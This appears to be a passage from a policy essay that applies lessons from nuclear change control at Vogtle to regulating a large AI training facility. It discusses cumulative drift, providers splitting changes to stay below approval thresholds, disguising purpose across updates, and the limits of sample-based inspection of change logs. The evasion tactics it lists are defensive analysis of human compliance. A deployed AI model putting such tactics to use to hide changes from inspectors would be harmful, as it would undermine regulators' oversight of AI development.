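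Section 50.59 is open to this kind of drift. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, the plant description used for each new evaluation includes the results of earlier evaluations. This prevents engineers from relying on an outdated description, but they also measure each small increase from a starting point that may already have moved.

The remedy is to compare every change with the original acceptance as well as with the present state. The regulator could limit the total effect of all later changes on each numerical criterion, and require a new acceptance when the provider reaches that limit. Inspectors could also rebuild the full list of changes and repeat a sample of the original tests every year and before each new kind of training run. Westinghouse is doing something similar with its reactor design used at Vogtle. According to Nuclear Engineering International, it has applied to renew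 the design's certificate and include the changes approved during construction, so that future builders start from one updated description.

An allowance works only for things that people can add up, and three new tools, a smaller night shift and a rewritten training program have no common unit. An experienced reviewer may see that together they have weakened the monitoring, but another could easily disagree.

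### Changes split to stay below a limit

If additions of fewer than 1,000 accelerators needed only a report, the provider could install 20,000 in 40 batches of 500. Splitting is a common way around thresholds, but it can also happen without any dishonest intent, because builders often hand over equipment in small blocks.

The regulator should set the limit on the total. Alder Creek's acceptance covers 100,000 accelerators, so any accelerator beyond that needs approval, whether it is added alone or in a batch of 1,000. For changes without a natural total, the regulator could treat all changes made for the same purpose in the previous 12 months as one change.

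Purpose is harder to prove than quantity. The developer might describe ten code updates as separate repairs when together they create a new training method. A company could also spread its changes over 13 months. Inspectors could read internal plans and interview engineers to find the common purpose, but they'd sometimes be wrong.

### Patches delayed by approval

If the regulator took as long to approve a security patch as the NRC took to approve its fastest Vogtle amendment, Alder Creek would run with a known flaw for 52 of its 90 pretraining days. A change-control system that delays patches this long makes the facility less safe than it would be with no system.

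The emergency route avoids the wait, so staff might also use it for ordinary updates. The regulator should publish how often each company uses it and review every case afterwards. If the later tests fail, the provider should have to isolate the affected servers or restore a safe earlier version.

Patching quickly is also risky, because a patch can itself be faulty or malicious. An attacker who had broken into the manufacturer could reach all 12,500 servers through one signed update. Installing the update on 125 servers first and watching them for a few hours would catch some faults, but a patient attacker would write code that stayed inactive for longer. It is sometimes safer to disconnect the vulnerable part and wait, which is easy for a spare maintenance port but very expensive for the network that links the accelerators.

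### A regulator with too many notices

At Vogtle, Southern Nuclear told the NRC only nine times that something had undermined an ITAAC item it had already closed. Alder Creek may replace more than nine servers in a day. At 20 replacements a day, the provider would make 7,300 log entries a year. An inspector who spent 20 minutes on each entry would need over 2,400 hours a year, more than a full-time job, to review the simplest type of change at one facility.

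Inspectors should therefore use a computer to read routine entries and check a random sample of them against the machines. If 1% of the entries are false, checking 298 of them, the same number as for accelerators, would probably find at least one false entry and take about 100 hours. Nist and Lopez-Santiago report that inspectors at Vogtle wasted time pursuing items chosen in advance because the construction schedule kept changing. They also recommend sampling, but with items chosen by risk from the work in progress.

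A sample that size would include only about 4% of the year's entries, so it would probably miss a single outside link recorded as a cable repair. Independent meters and cable searches have to cover such cases. Penalties for misclassifying a change would also help, but if they were too harsh, the provider would protect itself by requesting approval for every change and overload the regulator again.

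Sampling reduces the work but still needs people who can tell a harmless update from a dangerous one. The NRC is struggling to keep such people. FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD* reports that the agency has lost staff unusually fast and that the White House's 2027 budget proposal would cut nearly 200 more posts. An NRC commissioner told Congress in May that those who had left were the most senior and experienced. A new AI regulator would have to compete for experts with the companies it inspected. If it couldn't hire enough of them, it would have to allow fewer kinds of change without approval or leave the ones it allowed unchecked.
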